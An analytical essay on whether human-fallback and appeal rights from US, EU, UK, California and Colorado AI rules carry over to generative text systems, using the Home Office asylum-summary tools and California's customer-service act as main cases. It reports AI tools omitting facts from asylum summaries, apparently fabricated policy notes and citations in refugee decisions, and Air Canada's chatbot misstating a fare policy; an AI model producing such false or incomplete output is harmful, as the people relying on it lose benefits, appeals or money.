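# Human fallback for generative AI: do rules written for predictive systems work for text and image generators?

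## What the human fallback principle requires, and the systems it was written for

Human fallback is the idea that people who use an automated system, or whose lives its output affects, should be able to turn to a human being. Its main statement in the United States is the fifth principle of the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a white paper that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued in October 2022 after a year of public consultation. The principle, titled "Human Alternatives, Consideration, and Fallback", covers two services. A human alternative is a service run by a person that someone can choose instead of the automated one. In human consideration, a person reviews an outcome after the fact and has the power to change it.

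The examples in the white paper mostly concern software that scores, flags or admits people. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, and offices that used computers to sort claims can now also use them to write to claimants. Whether the same duties suit both kinds of software depends on what those duties require.

### Opting out and asking for a second look

According to the White House page on the principle, people should be able to opt out of an automated system in favor of a human alternative "where appropriate". Whether it is appropriate depends on what people can reasonably expect in the setting, with particular attention to accessibility and especially harmful impacts. Sometimes the law requires an alternative, for example where a disabled person has a right to a reasonable accommodation. Anyone who has the choice should get a short, clear notice of it and should not be worse off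 for opting out.

The second duty is "timely human consideration and remedy". It arises when a system fails or makes an error, and also when a person wants to contest its effect on them. A person contesting an effect doesn't have to prove a malfunction, so a loan applicant can ask a person to review the decision even if the model scored them as its designers intended.

The White House said a good fallback should be proportionate, accessible, convenient, equitable, timely, effective and maintained. A convenient fallback is not unreasonably burdensome compared with the automated service, and a maintained one stays open for as long as the system runs. In a proportionate fallback, staffing and oversight increase with the system's potential to affect rights, opportunities or access. Systems that only "provide input to high-stakes decisions" are among those that need more of both. For accessibility,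 an organization should check that people who had trouble with the automated system can use the fallback, since they are the most likely to need it. A help line that callers can reach only through the app that locked them out would not be accessible. Equity covers results as well as access, so a fallback is not equitable if reviewers correct mistakes more readily for some groups than for others.

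How quickly a person should be available depends on the system. Where delay itself causes harm, as with voting, health care or withheld wages, a person should be available immediately, if possible before the harm occurs. The example on the page is a building manager who can open the door when the card reader fails.

Effectiveness is probably the most demanding of the seven. Suppose a claimant wins her appeal against a mistaken fraud flag and a clerk clears it in the claims database, but a separate collections program keeps docking her pay. To pass the test, the organization has to apply the new decision in every component of the system, reverse the effects of the old one, and guard against the same error in the future.

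Reviewers need training too, partly to counter automation bias. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies' spending and management, later defined the term in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It means people's tendency to give too much weight to an automated system's suggestions and to overlook, or fail to look for, evidence against them. When a reviewer has a strong automation bias, the review becomes a formality, and experimenters have tried to measure how often that happens.

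Extra duties apply in sensitive domains such as criminal justice, employment, education and health. In these domains, an automated system should not intervene directly in a high-risk situation, such as a sentencing decision or medical care, without human consideration. It may still play a role in "directly providing information" to people. That allowance is much less safe when the system composes the information itself, because it sometimes makes it up. The allowance probably seemed safe in 2022, if the information was a case status or an amount due.

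Lastly, organizations should publish figures on who chooses the human alternative, how many requests for review come in and of what type, how many are repeat requests, and the mean and maximum waiting times. These figures all come from requests, so they leave out errors that nobody notices.

### The cases behind the principle

The White House page gives five examples of harm. One is the software used in many parts of the country to compare the signature on a mail-in ballot with the one on file. It is less likely to work correctly for voters with disabilities, with short or hyphenated names, or with names they have changed. The remedy is a "curing" process in which voters confirm or replace their signatures; at least 24 states had laws requiring one. In another example, a fraud detection system for unemployment insurance wrongly flagged people whose files contained slight discrepancies. They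 had wages withheld and tax returns seized, with no chance to explain themselves to anyone. In a third, a woman could not get pain relief because a hospital's software confused her medication history with her dog's. She tracked down the cause, but the doctors were afraid to override the system. The page also describes a large corporation (the footnote cites a Bloomberg report on Amazon) that let an automated system fire workers without human review or appeal.

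Each of these four cases involves one identifiable person, who knows or soon finds out that something has happened to her, and one outcome, such as a rejected ballot or a dismissal. Each also involves one record that a person with authority could correct, and correcting it should change the outcome. The patient's case shows that finding the faulty record is not enough if staff are afraid to act on it, though even there the right answer was not hard to establish.

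The fifth example differs because the harm did not require a software error. Colorado required applicants for unemployment benefits to have a smartphone to verify their identity, and no human option was readily available. People without the right phone could not apply. They needed another way to verify their identity when they applied, which a right of appeal does not provide.

The White House listed customer-service chatbots "with escalation to a human support team" among the principle's examples of good practice. The chatbot is the first point of contact, and staff answer calls and deal with complicated requests. The worst the chatbot does in this example is fail to help. The example doesn't cover a chatbot that gives a wrong answer which the customer believes and acts on.

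The white paper's formal scope is wider than its examples. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy applied the principles to any automated system that could meaningfully affect rights, opportunities or access to critical resources or services. "Automated system" includes software that merely interacts with individuals, and the critical resources include "non-deceptive information about goods and services". That wording arguably covers a chatbot that misstates a refund policy. The office also described "nudification" apps, which are plainly generative and create fake nude images of people without their consent. But it put them under the principle on safe and effective systems. It is hard to see what a right to opt out would have meant for the victims, who may never have used the app.

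An appendix lists the kinds of system the office had in mind. Most are tools such as risk assessments, tenant screening, credit scoring and fraud detection. One entry covers systems that support benefits adjudicators by "collating or analyzing information", a description that would now fit a language model that summarizes a claimant's file.

### A fraud flag and a letter

A predictive system gives a score, a label or a yes/no answer about a case, such as a credit score, a fraud flag or a signature match. Its designers fix the range of possible outputs in advance, so a reviewer knows what a different answer would look like. A generative system produces new text, images, sound or code in reply to a request. Text generators run on large language models, which are trained on enormous quantities of writing and compose an answer piece by piece by calculating what is likely to come next.

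A text generator produces likely text, which is often but not necessarily true. A hallucination is a generated statement that is presented as fact but is false or has no support in the source. Oesterling, Bhalla and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, noted that people had already treated such statements as facts in legal proceedings and academic work. They added that having a model retrieve documents before it answers can make it more factual but does not solve the problem.

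Whether a system is predictive or generative depends as much on how an organization uses the model as on how the model works. For example, an agency that asks a language model whether a claim looks fraudulent, and accepts only "yes" or "no", is using it as a predictive system.

An imaginary federal benefits agency uses both predictive and generative systems. Its fraud detection program compares a claimant's declared income with other data and labels her claim "likely fraud", which stops her payments. When she contests the label, a reviewer opens the file, sees that the program counted a one-off insurance payout as wages, and changes the label. Her payments resume. The reviewer only had to decide whether the label was correct, and could tell when that question was settled.

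Now a caseworker asks a language model to draft the letter telling the same claimant about the investigation and her rights. Twenty-nine of the letter's thirty sentences are right, but the other gives her sixty days to appeal when the rules allow thirty. She has no reason to doubt it, so she appeals on day forty-five and is too late.

The principle's opt-out is easy to apply to this letter, since a caseworker can write it unaided. Human consideration is harder, because the claimant cannot contest an error she does not know about, and there is no single database field that someone could correct to fix the letter. To find the error before the letter went out, the caseworker would have had to check every sentence against the rules and the file. Even once the letter is corrected, remedying the missed deadline takes a separate decision about her case. Preventing a repeat is also difficult, because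 a second draft from the same model may get the deadline right and something else wrong.

Recordkeeping can differ as well. Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, whether AI material is a federal record depends on how officials use it, for instance whether they rely on it in a decision, circulate it or put it into an agency system. Using an AI platform does not in itself create a record. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) emphasized the guidance's exemption for AI used for "personal convenience". A fraud flag that sits in the claims system and stops a payment very probably counts as a record, and so does the letter once the agency has sent it, but the prompt and the uncirculated first draft may not. The agency could therefore have had no duty to keep the material that would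 show a claimant where the wrong deadline came from.

Oesterling and colleagues took a different view of how well the principle applies to generative AI. Their guide goes through the white paper's principles and describes what changes for generative systems. They found that explanation changes a good deal, because many methods for explaining a prediction may not carry over to long texts or images. They gave human fallback one sentence, saying that the principle "remains the same for both predictive and generative systems". The opinion is informed, since one of the four, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, had worked at the White House office while it was preparing the white paper, but they gave no argument for it. They also called human alternatives "relatively straightforward" to implement, because a practitioner can add an option to select a human operator. That is a fair description of the opt-out,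 but it doesn't explain how a person would find and remedy the one bad sentence in thirty.

### From white paper to federal guidance

The white paper was never law. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy described it as "non-binding" and said it created no enforceable rights. The White House page is now in an archive of the Biden administration's website, under a notice that the material is "frozen in time".

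Some of the duties became binding on federal agencies through memorandum M-24-10, which OMB issued on March 28, 2024, but the memorandum gave members of the public no rights. Its strictest rules covered "rights-impacting" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action that has a legal or similarly significant effect on a specific individual or entity. Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to follow the rules or stop using the system, unless they obtained an extension or a waiver. In April 2025, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, replaced M-24-10.

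| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opting out to a person | Where practicable, with exceptions | Only from pilot programs, when possible |
| Human review and appeal | Where practicable, through a "fallback and escalation system" | "When appropriate" |
| Telling people about an adverse decision | Agencies must notify them | No such duty among the minimum practices |
| Staff training | Must address automation bias | Must cover interpreting output and managing risks; no mention of automation bias |
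| Generative AI | Safeguards and oversight; suggested contract terms | A policy on acceptable use within 270 days |

Agencies did not have to offer the 2024 opt-out where they used AI solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud, presumably because fraudsters would use it. So a claimant falsely flagged for fraud, one of the white paper's examples, could appeal but could not opt out. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive the opt-out if a human alternative would be less fair, or if offering it would impose undue hardship on the agency.

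OMB's 2024 guidance on generative AI was mainly about buying and testing it. OMB told agencies to establish safeguards and encouraged them to include contract provisions such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad output) and labels for generated content. These passages do not mention opt-outs or appeals. The fallback duties applied to generated output through a separate list of uses that OMB presumed to be rights-impacting. The list included copying a person's likeness or voice without express consent, and translating official communications when the responses are legally binding. Oesterling and colleagues had given online machine translators as an example of software that may need no human alternative. The two positions are compatible because OMB's list covered particular uses, and the same program can translate a menu or a benefits notice.

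The 2025 change came after a new president took office. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, President Trump revoked his predecessor's 2023 order on AI. The revocation left in place the actions agencies had taken under that order, but Trump then signed another order that started a review of them. When the White House (2025) announced the new memoranda, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy" and outdated procurement.

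OMB's newer guidance keeps only part of the earlier human fallback requirements. It retains the right to have a decision reviewed, in weaker language, but drops the general right to opt out. The loss of the duty to notify people may matter more than either change, because people rarely appeal against something they have not heard about. OMB kept legally binding translation on its list of uses presumed to be "high-impact", the new name for the category, but removed the copying of people's likenesses and voices.

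Both memoranda use the "principal basis" threshold, which for generative systems may matter more than the list of duties. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the federal civil service, advised agencies on how to apply it. OPM concluded that AI used to evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). It reasoned that when an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the work product, the official's review justifies the decision. In its view, the AI output is then no longer the principal basis for the decision, so the minimum practices, including the chance to appeal, do not apply.

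Under the white paper's proportionality test, by contrast, systems that provide input to high-stakes decisions were supposed to get more human fallback. OMB had also written that a system can be high-impact with or without human oversight, and the personnel office accepted that oversight alone does not exempt a system. The classification therefore depends on whether the official's review is really independent. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but told FedScoop that a tool can have "a really significant impact on an outcome" and still not be classified as high-impact. He was referring to AI that assesses candidates, writes summaries of them and makes recommendations. Under the personnel office's reading, a candidate who loses a job because of a bad summary has generally been turned down by a person.

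## When generated text counts as a decision that can be appealed

The US personnel office, like some other bodies, treats a decision as human once an official has adopted it. Most laws that give people a right to human review apply it to an automated "decision". When a language model summarizes a file or drafts a letter, a person usually makes the decision, so the right may never arise, even if the text shaped the result. Whether it does depends largely on how each law defines "decision".

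### Four definitions of an automated decision

The best-known definition is in Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a benefit has a legal effect, and rejecting an online loan application is similarly significant. An organization may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, the law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organization relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

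The word "solely" excludes most generated text. If a clerk decides a claim and a model drafts the letter, the clerk made the decision. The same is normally true when the clerk reads a generated summary first. A recommendation is also excluded if the clerk actually considers it, although European regulators have long held that a token human signature does not count as human involvement. Refusals that a model writes and sends without human review would be covered.

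The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox described the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. The change took effect on February 5, 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions. The new section of the UK's version of the GDPR, *Automated individual decision-making*, defines a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The rules still apply only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

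The requirement that human involvement be "meaningful" should help a claimant whose caseworker only clicked "approve". But the only factor the Act requires people to consider when judging that involvement is how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically. That factor suits a credit score, whereas a plain summary of an interview may not evaluate anyone, so the amount of profiling is a poor guide to how much the summary influenced the caseworker.

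California's privacy regulator has a more concrete test. Its regulations, which businesses must follow by January 1, 2027, cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making about jobs, housing, lending, education or health care. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A hiring manager who reads only a model's summaries of the applications arguably hasn't analyzed the other relevant information, so the rules would cover the summaries. The regulations apply to businesses, so they wouldn't help someone dealing with a state benefits office. In many cases, they also let a business avoid offering an opt-out, which the white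 paper calls a human alternative, if it offers human consideration, here an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

Colorado's new law probably reaches furthest. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, 2026, repealing the state's 2024 AI law before that law took effect. The new law will apply from January 1, 2027, unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It covers automated decision-making technology used to "materially influence" a consequential decision, so it can still apply when a person makes the final decision. Its duties include notice, an explanation, a chance to correct data and meaningful human review, according to Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*.

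A generated recommendation is clearly a kind of output that Colorado's AI law covers. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026) lists predictions, recommendations and classifications as examples, but not summaries. But it would be hard to argue that a summary has no material influence on an official who reads it instead of the file. The law has a large exclusion for fraud prevention technology, including identity verification, which is the kind of check in the white paper's Colorado example.

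### When a score is itself the decision

The strongest argument for bringing summaries under Article 22 comes from a ruling about credit scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender a poor score for an applicant, and the lender refused the loan. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that it had made no decision, since the lender had refused the loan.

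The EU Court of Justice disagreed on December 7, 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice also worried that if only the refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have no rights under Article 22 against the company that calculated the score, and the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

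Some of this reasoning applies to a case summary that an official reads instead of the file. The official cannot explain why the model left out an episode, just as the lender could not explain the score. The court also read "decision" broadly, looking at what happened in practice rather than who signed the refusal.

A low credit score points toward refusal, whereas two officials could read the same neutral summary and reach opposite results. It is also much easier to show that someone draws strongly on a score, because a court can compare scores with refusals. Showing this for a summary would require giving officials different summaries of the same file and seeing whether their decisions changed. The ruling probably extends to a generated recommendation that officials almost always follow, and to a summary that rates a claimant's credibility. It is less likely to cover a neutral summary,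 unless the official reads nothing else. UK courts may take the ruling into account but are not bound by it.

| Law | Summary read before deciding | Recommendation | Letter drafted after deciding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Probably outside | Inside if officials nearly always follow it | Outside |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Outside unless the official's part is a formality | Outside unless the official's part is a formality | Outside |
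| California regulations | Inside if the person considers nothing else | Inside if the person considers nothing else | Outside |
| Colorado law, from 2027 | Probably inside | Inside | Outside |

### The Home Office's trial of asylum summaries

In 2024 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, tested a language model that summarizes asylum interview transcripts for the caseworkers who decide the claims. A transcript can run to 50 pages or more.

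The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week trial phases in two offices, which the ministry chose because they were available. Sixty caseworkers used AI summaries in the first phase and 45 in the second, and each phase had a comparison group of 15. The caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Based on times the caseworkers reported themselves, those with summaries spent an average of 23 minutes (32 percent) less on the transcript.

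Technical specialists checked each summary before any caseworker saw it, and withdrew 9 percent because of inaccurate or missing information. Of the caseworkers who used the rest, 23 percent said they were not fully confident in them. That is probably six people, since the ministry based its survey results on 26 responses.

The ministry concluded that the tool had neither improved nor harmed the quality of decisions, because its assessors reviewed a sample from both groups and upheld a similar proportion in each. But the specialists had already removed the bad summaries, so the comparison shows how caseworkers decide when a second person has checked every summary, which is not how the tool works now.

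None of the caseworkers interviewed thought the summary had influenced their decision. This is weak evidence, because caseworkers can't notice the effect of a fact the summary left out. It also wasn't easy to trace a suspected error, because the designers had left out references to the transcript to keep the trial technically simple.

Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, argued that the 23 minutes saved were time caseworkers would have spent reading the transcript, so the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the record. This goes slightly too far, since people read faster when they already know the outline of a story. But the ministry did not report how much of the transcript the caseworkers read, which would have helped to settle whether they used the summary as a guide or a substitute.

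### What happened after the rollout

The ministry gave the summaries to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. Caseworkers already had a chat-style search assistant for policy on claimants' home countries, which the ministry had rolled out in July 2025. The digital rights organization Open Rights Group then spent six months gathering information through parliamentary questions and freedom of information requests. The group reported in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, that the summaries and the search assistant both run on OpenAI's GPT-4o and that nobody routinely checks the quality of the search assistant's answers.

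Specialists no longer check every summary either. They examined 203 between April and July, of which 45 (22 percent) failed, 139 passed, and 19 appear in neither count. A second review covered 56 summaries that had failed or raised a concern, and 30 failed again. Counting only those 30 gives a failure rate of 15 percent. According to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, the 203 checks covered about 0.3 percent of an estimated 70,000 cases.

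Both failure rates are higher than the trial's 9 percent, but the specialists now use a different marking scheme. Illingworth reported that a summary fails if it is no use for getting oriented in the case or if it scores 2 or below for factual consistency. The specialists also score relevance, including whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a summary cannot fail for poor relevance alone. An accurate summary that omits a claimant's account of torture could therefore pass if the specialist still found it useful. In the trial, missing information was a reason to withdraw a summary.

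It is also unclear whether the time savings have led to faster decisions. According to the Open Rights Group's analysis, the ministry made about 42 percent fewer initial decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision rose by 29 percent. Many factors besides the tools could explain these changes.

The Home Office has maintained throughout that people make the decisions. A spokesperson said the tools "cannot be used in isolation and do not make decisions on claims" (Bot Mutiny, *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports*, 2026). Ministers add that caseworkers still read all the evidence and that managers check this monthly. Alsherif and Deen pointed out in *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) that caseworkers do not have to verify the generated text against the source. Both statements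 can be true, because a caseworker can read a 50-page transcript without comparing it with the summary line by line. On the Home Office's account, human involvement is meaningful, so the UK's right to human intervention does not apply.

Whether an output counts as a decision is harder to judge for general-purpose models than for older software, and Relins and Birks (2026) explained the reason in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*. When a narrow tool produces a risk score, people can identify what the tool contributed and who is responsible for acting on it. A general-purpose model does part of the analysis, so it is less clear where human judgment begins. For example, an asylum caseworker used to decide what mattered in a transcript, but now the model makes a first selection.

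### Can an applicant appeal a summary they never see?

A strong objection to a special right is that claimants can already appeal. Someone whose asylum claim the Home Office refuses can normally appeal to an independent tribunal, where a judge hears the claim afresh and can consider new evidence. That is a more thorough review than many organizations would offer under Article 22. *Humans in the lead* (2026), from London's Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), notes that many decisions outside Article 22 are still subject to human review under wider data protection law or rules for public bodies.

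Two recent cases show appeals and court review working well. In July 2026 a UK tribunal judge considered the case of a Moroccan woman who said she had fled forced marriage and domestic violence. The Home Office's refusal letter relied on a 2021 policy note as evidence that Morocco could protect her. According to The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use after fake evidence cited*, the judge found that the note had apparently never existed and that references to it bore hallmarks of AI. The Home Office later produced an unpublished internal note, which did not conclude that Morocco was generally safe for women in her position. Nobody has established that a model wrote the letter.

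In the other case, a Canadian refugee board member quoted a Federal Court ruling that does not exist on the central question of whether criminal harassment is a serious crime (Mach, 2026, *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status*). The Federal Court sent the case back in November 2026. The man's lawyer thinks the cause was carelessness, not AI, and the board tells its members not to use AI for decisions. The court did not need to know the cause, because the quotation was false and the decision rested on it.

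In both cases, the error was in the written decision, where a lawyer or judge could look up the source and fail to find it. Asylum claimants can correct the record of their interview, but the Home Office neither shows them the summary nor tells them that it used AI. Anna Turley, the minister responsible, confirmed in August 2026 that claimants are "not specifically told".

Suppose a claimant says in her interview that the police detained her twice, but the summary includes only one detention. If the refusal letter says she described a single detention, she can point to the transcript. If it says only that her account lacked detail, she cannot know that the caseworker may have overlooked half of it. She can still appeal, and she may well win, because the judge will hear about both detentions. But she will have waited months for a correction that a caseworker could have made in minutes, and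 the Home Office will not learn that its tool omitted a detention, so it cannot prevent the same error from happening again.

An applicant can appeal a decision based on a summary but not the summary itself. For asylum claims, this gap is only partial as long as the appeal remains available. Amnesty UK has warned that a new immigration bill would remove independent judicial scrutiny of Home Office decisions, the Electronic Immigration Network reported. The gap is much wider for job applicants and prospective tenants, who often have no general right of appeal.

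Data protection law offers another route that does not require an automated decision. People can generally ask for a copy of their personal data and have inaccuracies corrected, subject to exemptions that include one for immigration control. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group, three barristers stressed that the asylum tools create new text for the caseworker instead of indexing existing text. They concluded that parts of the current use, including the failure to inform applicants, are likely to be unlawful, according to *Home Office use of AI in asylum decisions may be unlawful*, a notice from Cloisters, the chambers of two of the barristers. The opinion is advice to a campaigning organization, not a ruling, but it points to a fairly simple remedy. The claimant could be sent the summary along with the transcript,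 since she is the person most likely to notice that an arrest is missing.

### The AI Act applies to uses, not decisions

The main duties in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, depend instead on what a system is for, regardless of who makes the final decision. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring, access to public benefits and helping authorities examine asylum applications. The UK is outside the Act, but an EU country that used a tool like the Home Office's could come under it even if caseworkers made every decision.

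A supplier of a summarising tool might use an exception in the Act. A system on the list is not high-risk if it only performs a preparatory task, or meets one of a few similar conditions, and does not materially influence the outcome. The exception never covers a system that profiles people. The Act's examples of preparatory work include indexing, searching and translating documents. Like these, a summary comes before the decision, but it also selects which facts the official reads first. The supplier makes the initial assessment, so the exception's effect will depend heavily on how strictly regulators check it.

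If the system is high-risk, Article 14 requires its supplier to design it so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes understanding its limits, staying alert to automation bias, and disregarding or overriding its output. The authority using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also tell people when it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them. A duty like this would give asylum claimants information that the Home Office has so far not provided. Anyone significantly harmed by a resulting decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role, but the Act does not give them a right to have a person take the decision again.

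These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published nine days before that deadline, postponed them to December 2, 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. Legislators blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight bodies, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. They also weakened a general duty on AI literacy, so organizations must now support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it is sufficient. Until December 2027, an asylum claimant in the EU whose caseworker relies on a generated summary will mostly depend on data protection law and an ordinary appeal.

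## Choosing a person instead of a chatbot

The human fallback principle lets people appeal a decision that has gone against them, and it also lets them opt out and deal with a person from the start. Lawmakers can require an opt-out without settling whether a summary or a letter counts as a decision, and California has now done so for customer service. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Right to Human Customer Service Act (AB 1609) on September 28, 2026. He presented it more as a convenience than as a right. According to *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026), he promised "less time running in circles with customer service chatbots".

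### What California's act requires

The act covers private businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026). During business hours, they must give customers a simple way to ask for a human agent on every platform where they provide customer service. Typing "agent" into a chat window or saying it on the phone should be enough, because the act accepts "commonly understood commands". They also may not present a chatbot as a person.

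When a customer asks for an agent, the business must make a good-faith effort either to connect them within 15 minutes or to give them a specific appointment within one business day. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) gives January 1, 2027 as the starting date. The act doesn't let customers insist on the 15-minute option, so a business could offer everyone an appointment. Once a customer reaches an agent, the business must try to keep any single wait to 15 minutes and the total wait to an hour. The 15-minute duty to connect doesn't apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail, which gives companies some reason to steer customers toward email.

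The act requires only a "good faith effort," so the duty is less strict than its numbers alone would make it. A business meets it by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" that it designed to achieve compliance. A company that keeps a customer waiting 40 minutes has therefore not necessarily broken the law. Only a public prosecutor can sue, for up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, $10,000 is 0.002 percent of annual revenue. The total could still be large if courts treat every mishandled call as a separate violation, which the act doesn't rule out.

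The exemptions leave out many of the people the White House had in mind in 2022. Hospitals are exempt, even for calls about billing or prior authorization, and so are credit bureaus. The act also excludes services with a free option, and telecommunications and water services that comply with state utility rules. It applies only to private businesses, so it does not help a claimant who cannot get through to a state benefits office.

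It is also unclear how well the act protects people who have not bought anything yet. An agent's work includes serving prospective customers, but the act identifies a Californian customer by the address on their account, and someone still comparing fares may not have an account.

The duty to provide a human agent does not depend on the technology a company uses. An April version of the bill covered only businesses that offered a chatbot, but the final act also covers companies that route callers through a conventional phone menu. In this respect the opt-out transfers easily to generative systems, since an agent can take the call whatever software the customer wanted to avoid.

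### From five minutes to good faith

The bill's author, Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, started with much stricter limits.

| | March 2026 version | April 2026 version | Final act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching a person | Within 5 minutes | Good-faith effort within 15 minutes | Good-faith effort within 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
| Longest single hold | 5 minutes | 15 minutes, in good faith | 15 minutes, in good faith |
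| Total time on hold | 10 minutes | 1 hour, in good faith | 1 hour, in good faith |
| Complaint process | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 per violation, for a pattern or practice | $10,000 | $5,000, then $10,000 |

The April version gave customers some control that they later lost. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), a business had to estimate the wait and let the customer choose whether to connect as soon as possible or make an appointment, and whether to communicate by text, email or phone. But one change favored customers, because prosecutors no longer have to show a pattern of violations.

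Zbur argued that automated systems often fail to understand complex or sensitive problems, repeat scripted responses, or disconnect people without solving anything. A district of the Communications Workers of America, a union with an interest in keeping agents employed, sponsored the bill. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), a coalition of unions added that someone who cannot reach a pharmacist may suffer as a result.

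Surveys support the claim that people dislike these systems. The Assembly committee cited an Ipsos white paper in which 88 percent of respondents preferred to talk to a human and only 35 percent said chatbots solved their problems effectively. The committee dated the paper to 2024, when chatbots were much less capable.

A newer poll suggests that part of the preference for a person depends on how well the automated system performs. Tangermann (2026) reported the results in *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI*. Only 13.6 percent of the 1,001 American adults polled trusted an AI with complex requests, but about 85 percent said they were somewhat or very likely to embrace an automated system that resolved their issue nine times out of ten. Parloa, which commissioned the poll, sells AI agents for customer service and so benefits from the second result. People also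 do not always predict correctly what they will accept.

Doctorow (2026), in *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots*, blamed the companies more than the software, arguing that a company that replaces a worker with AI usually doesn't care whether the task is done well. If he is right, the act will help less than its supporters hope, because such a company can also hire too few agents and train them badly.

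Business groups fought the bill throughout. In April, the California Chamber of Commerce wrote on behalf of a coalition that strict time limits would rush agents into mistakes (CalChamber, 2026). Its best example was a caller who claims to be the executor of a dead customer's estate and wants to transfer a pension. The agent has to verify the death and the caller's identity and legal authority, and hurrying makes fraud easier. This was a good objection to a limit of ten minutes' total hold time, but it has much less force against the final act, which allows an hour and excuses a business that tried to comply.

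Internet Works, an association of internet companies, argued that the bill would discourage useful AI, because offering a chatbot to even a few users could create expensive duties toward all users, including those of free services. The final act largely addresses this objection by excluding services with a free option and requiring companies to provide agents even if they scrap their chatbots.

*California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, pointed out that the five-minute version did not require companies to log their response times, so the attorney general would have had to rely on customers' complaints. This criticism proved more lasting, because lawmakers then dropped the complaint process without requiring logs. The White House had wanted organizations to publish their average and longest waits,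 figures that a prosecutor in California could have used.

New York City has proposed rules that would require businesses to keep such records. Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* reports that businesses would have to count, among other things, conversations with customers who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. A high count would suggest that the first conversation often failed. But the blog notes that the logs would not show whether customers who reached an agent got the charge corrected.

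The Reason Foundation proposed replacing the time limits with a standard based on whether customers get their problems resolved, by a person or a machine. This is appealing because someone who wants a refund mostly cares about getting it. But it is hard to decide what counts as resolved. If a customer gets a clear but false answer, says thank you and leaves, the company will probably record the problem as resolved.

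### The customer who has no reason to ask

Jake Moffatt got an answer of this kind from the chatbot on Air Canada's website in November 2022, after asking about bereavement fares following a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that a traveler could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after the trip. The reply linked to a page with Air Canada's policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the discount, but the airline refused.

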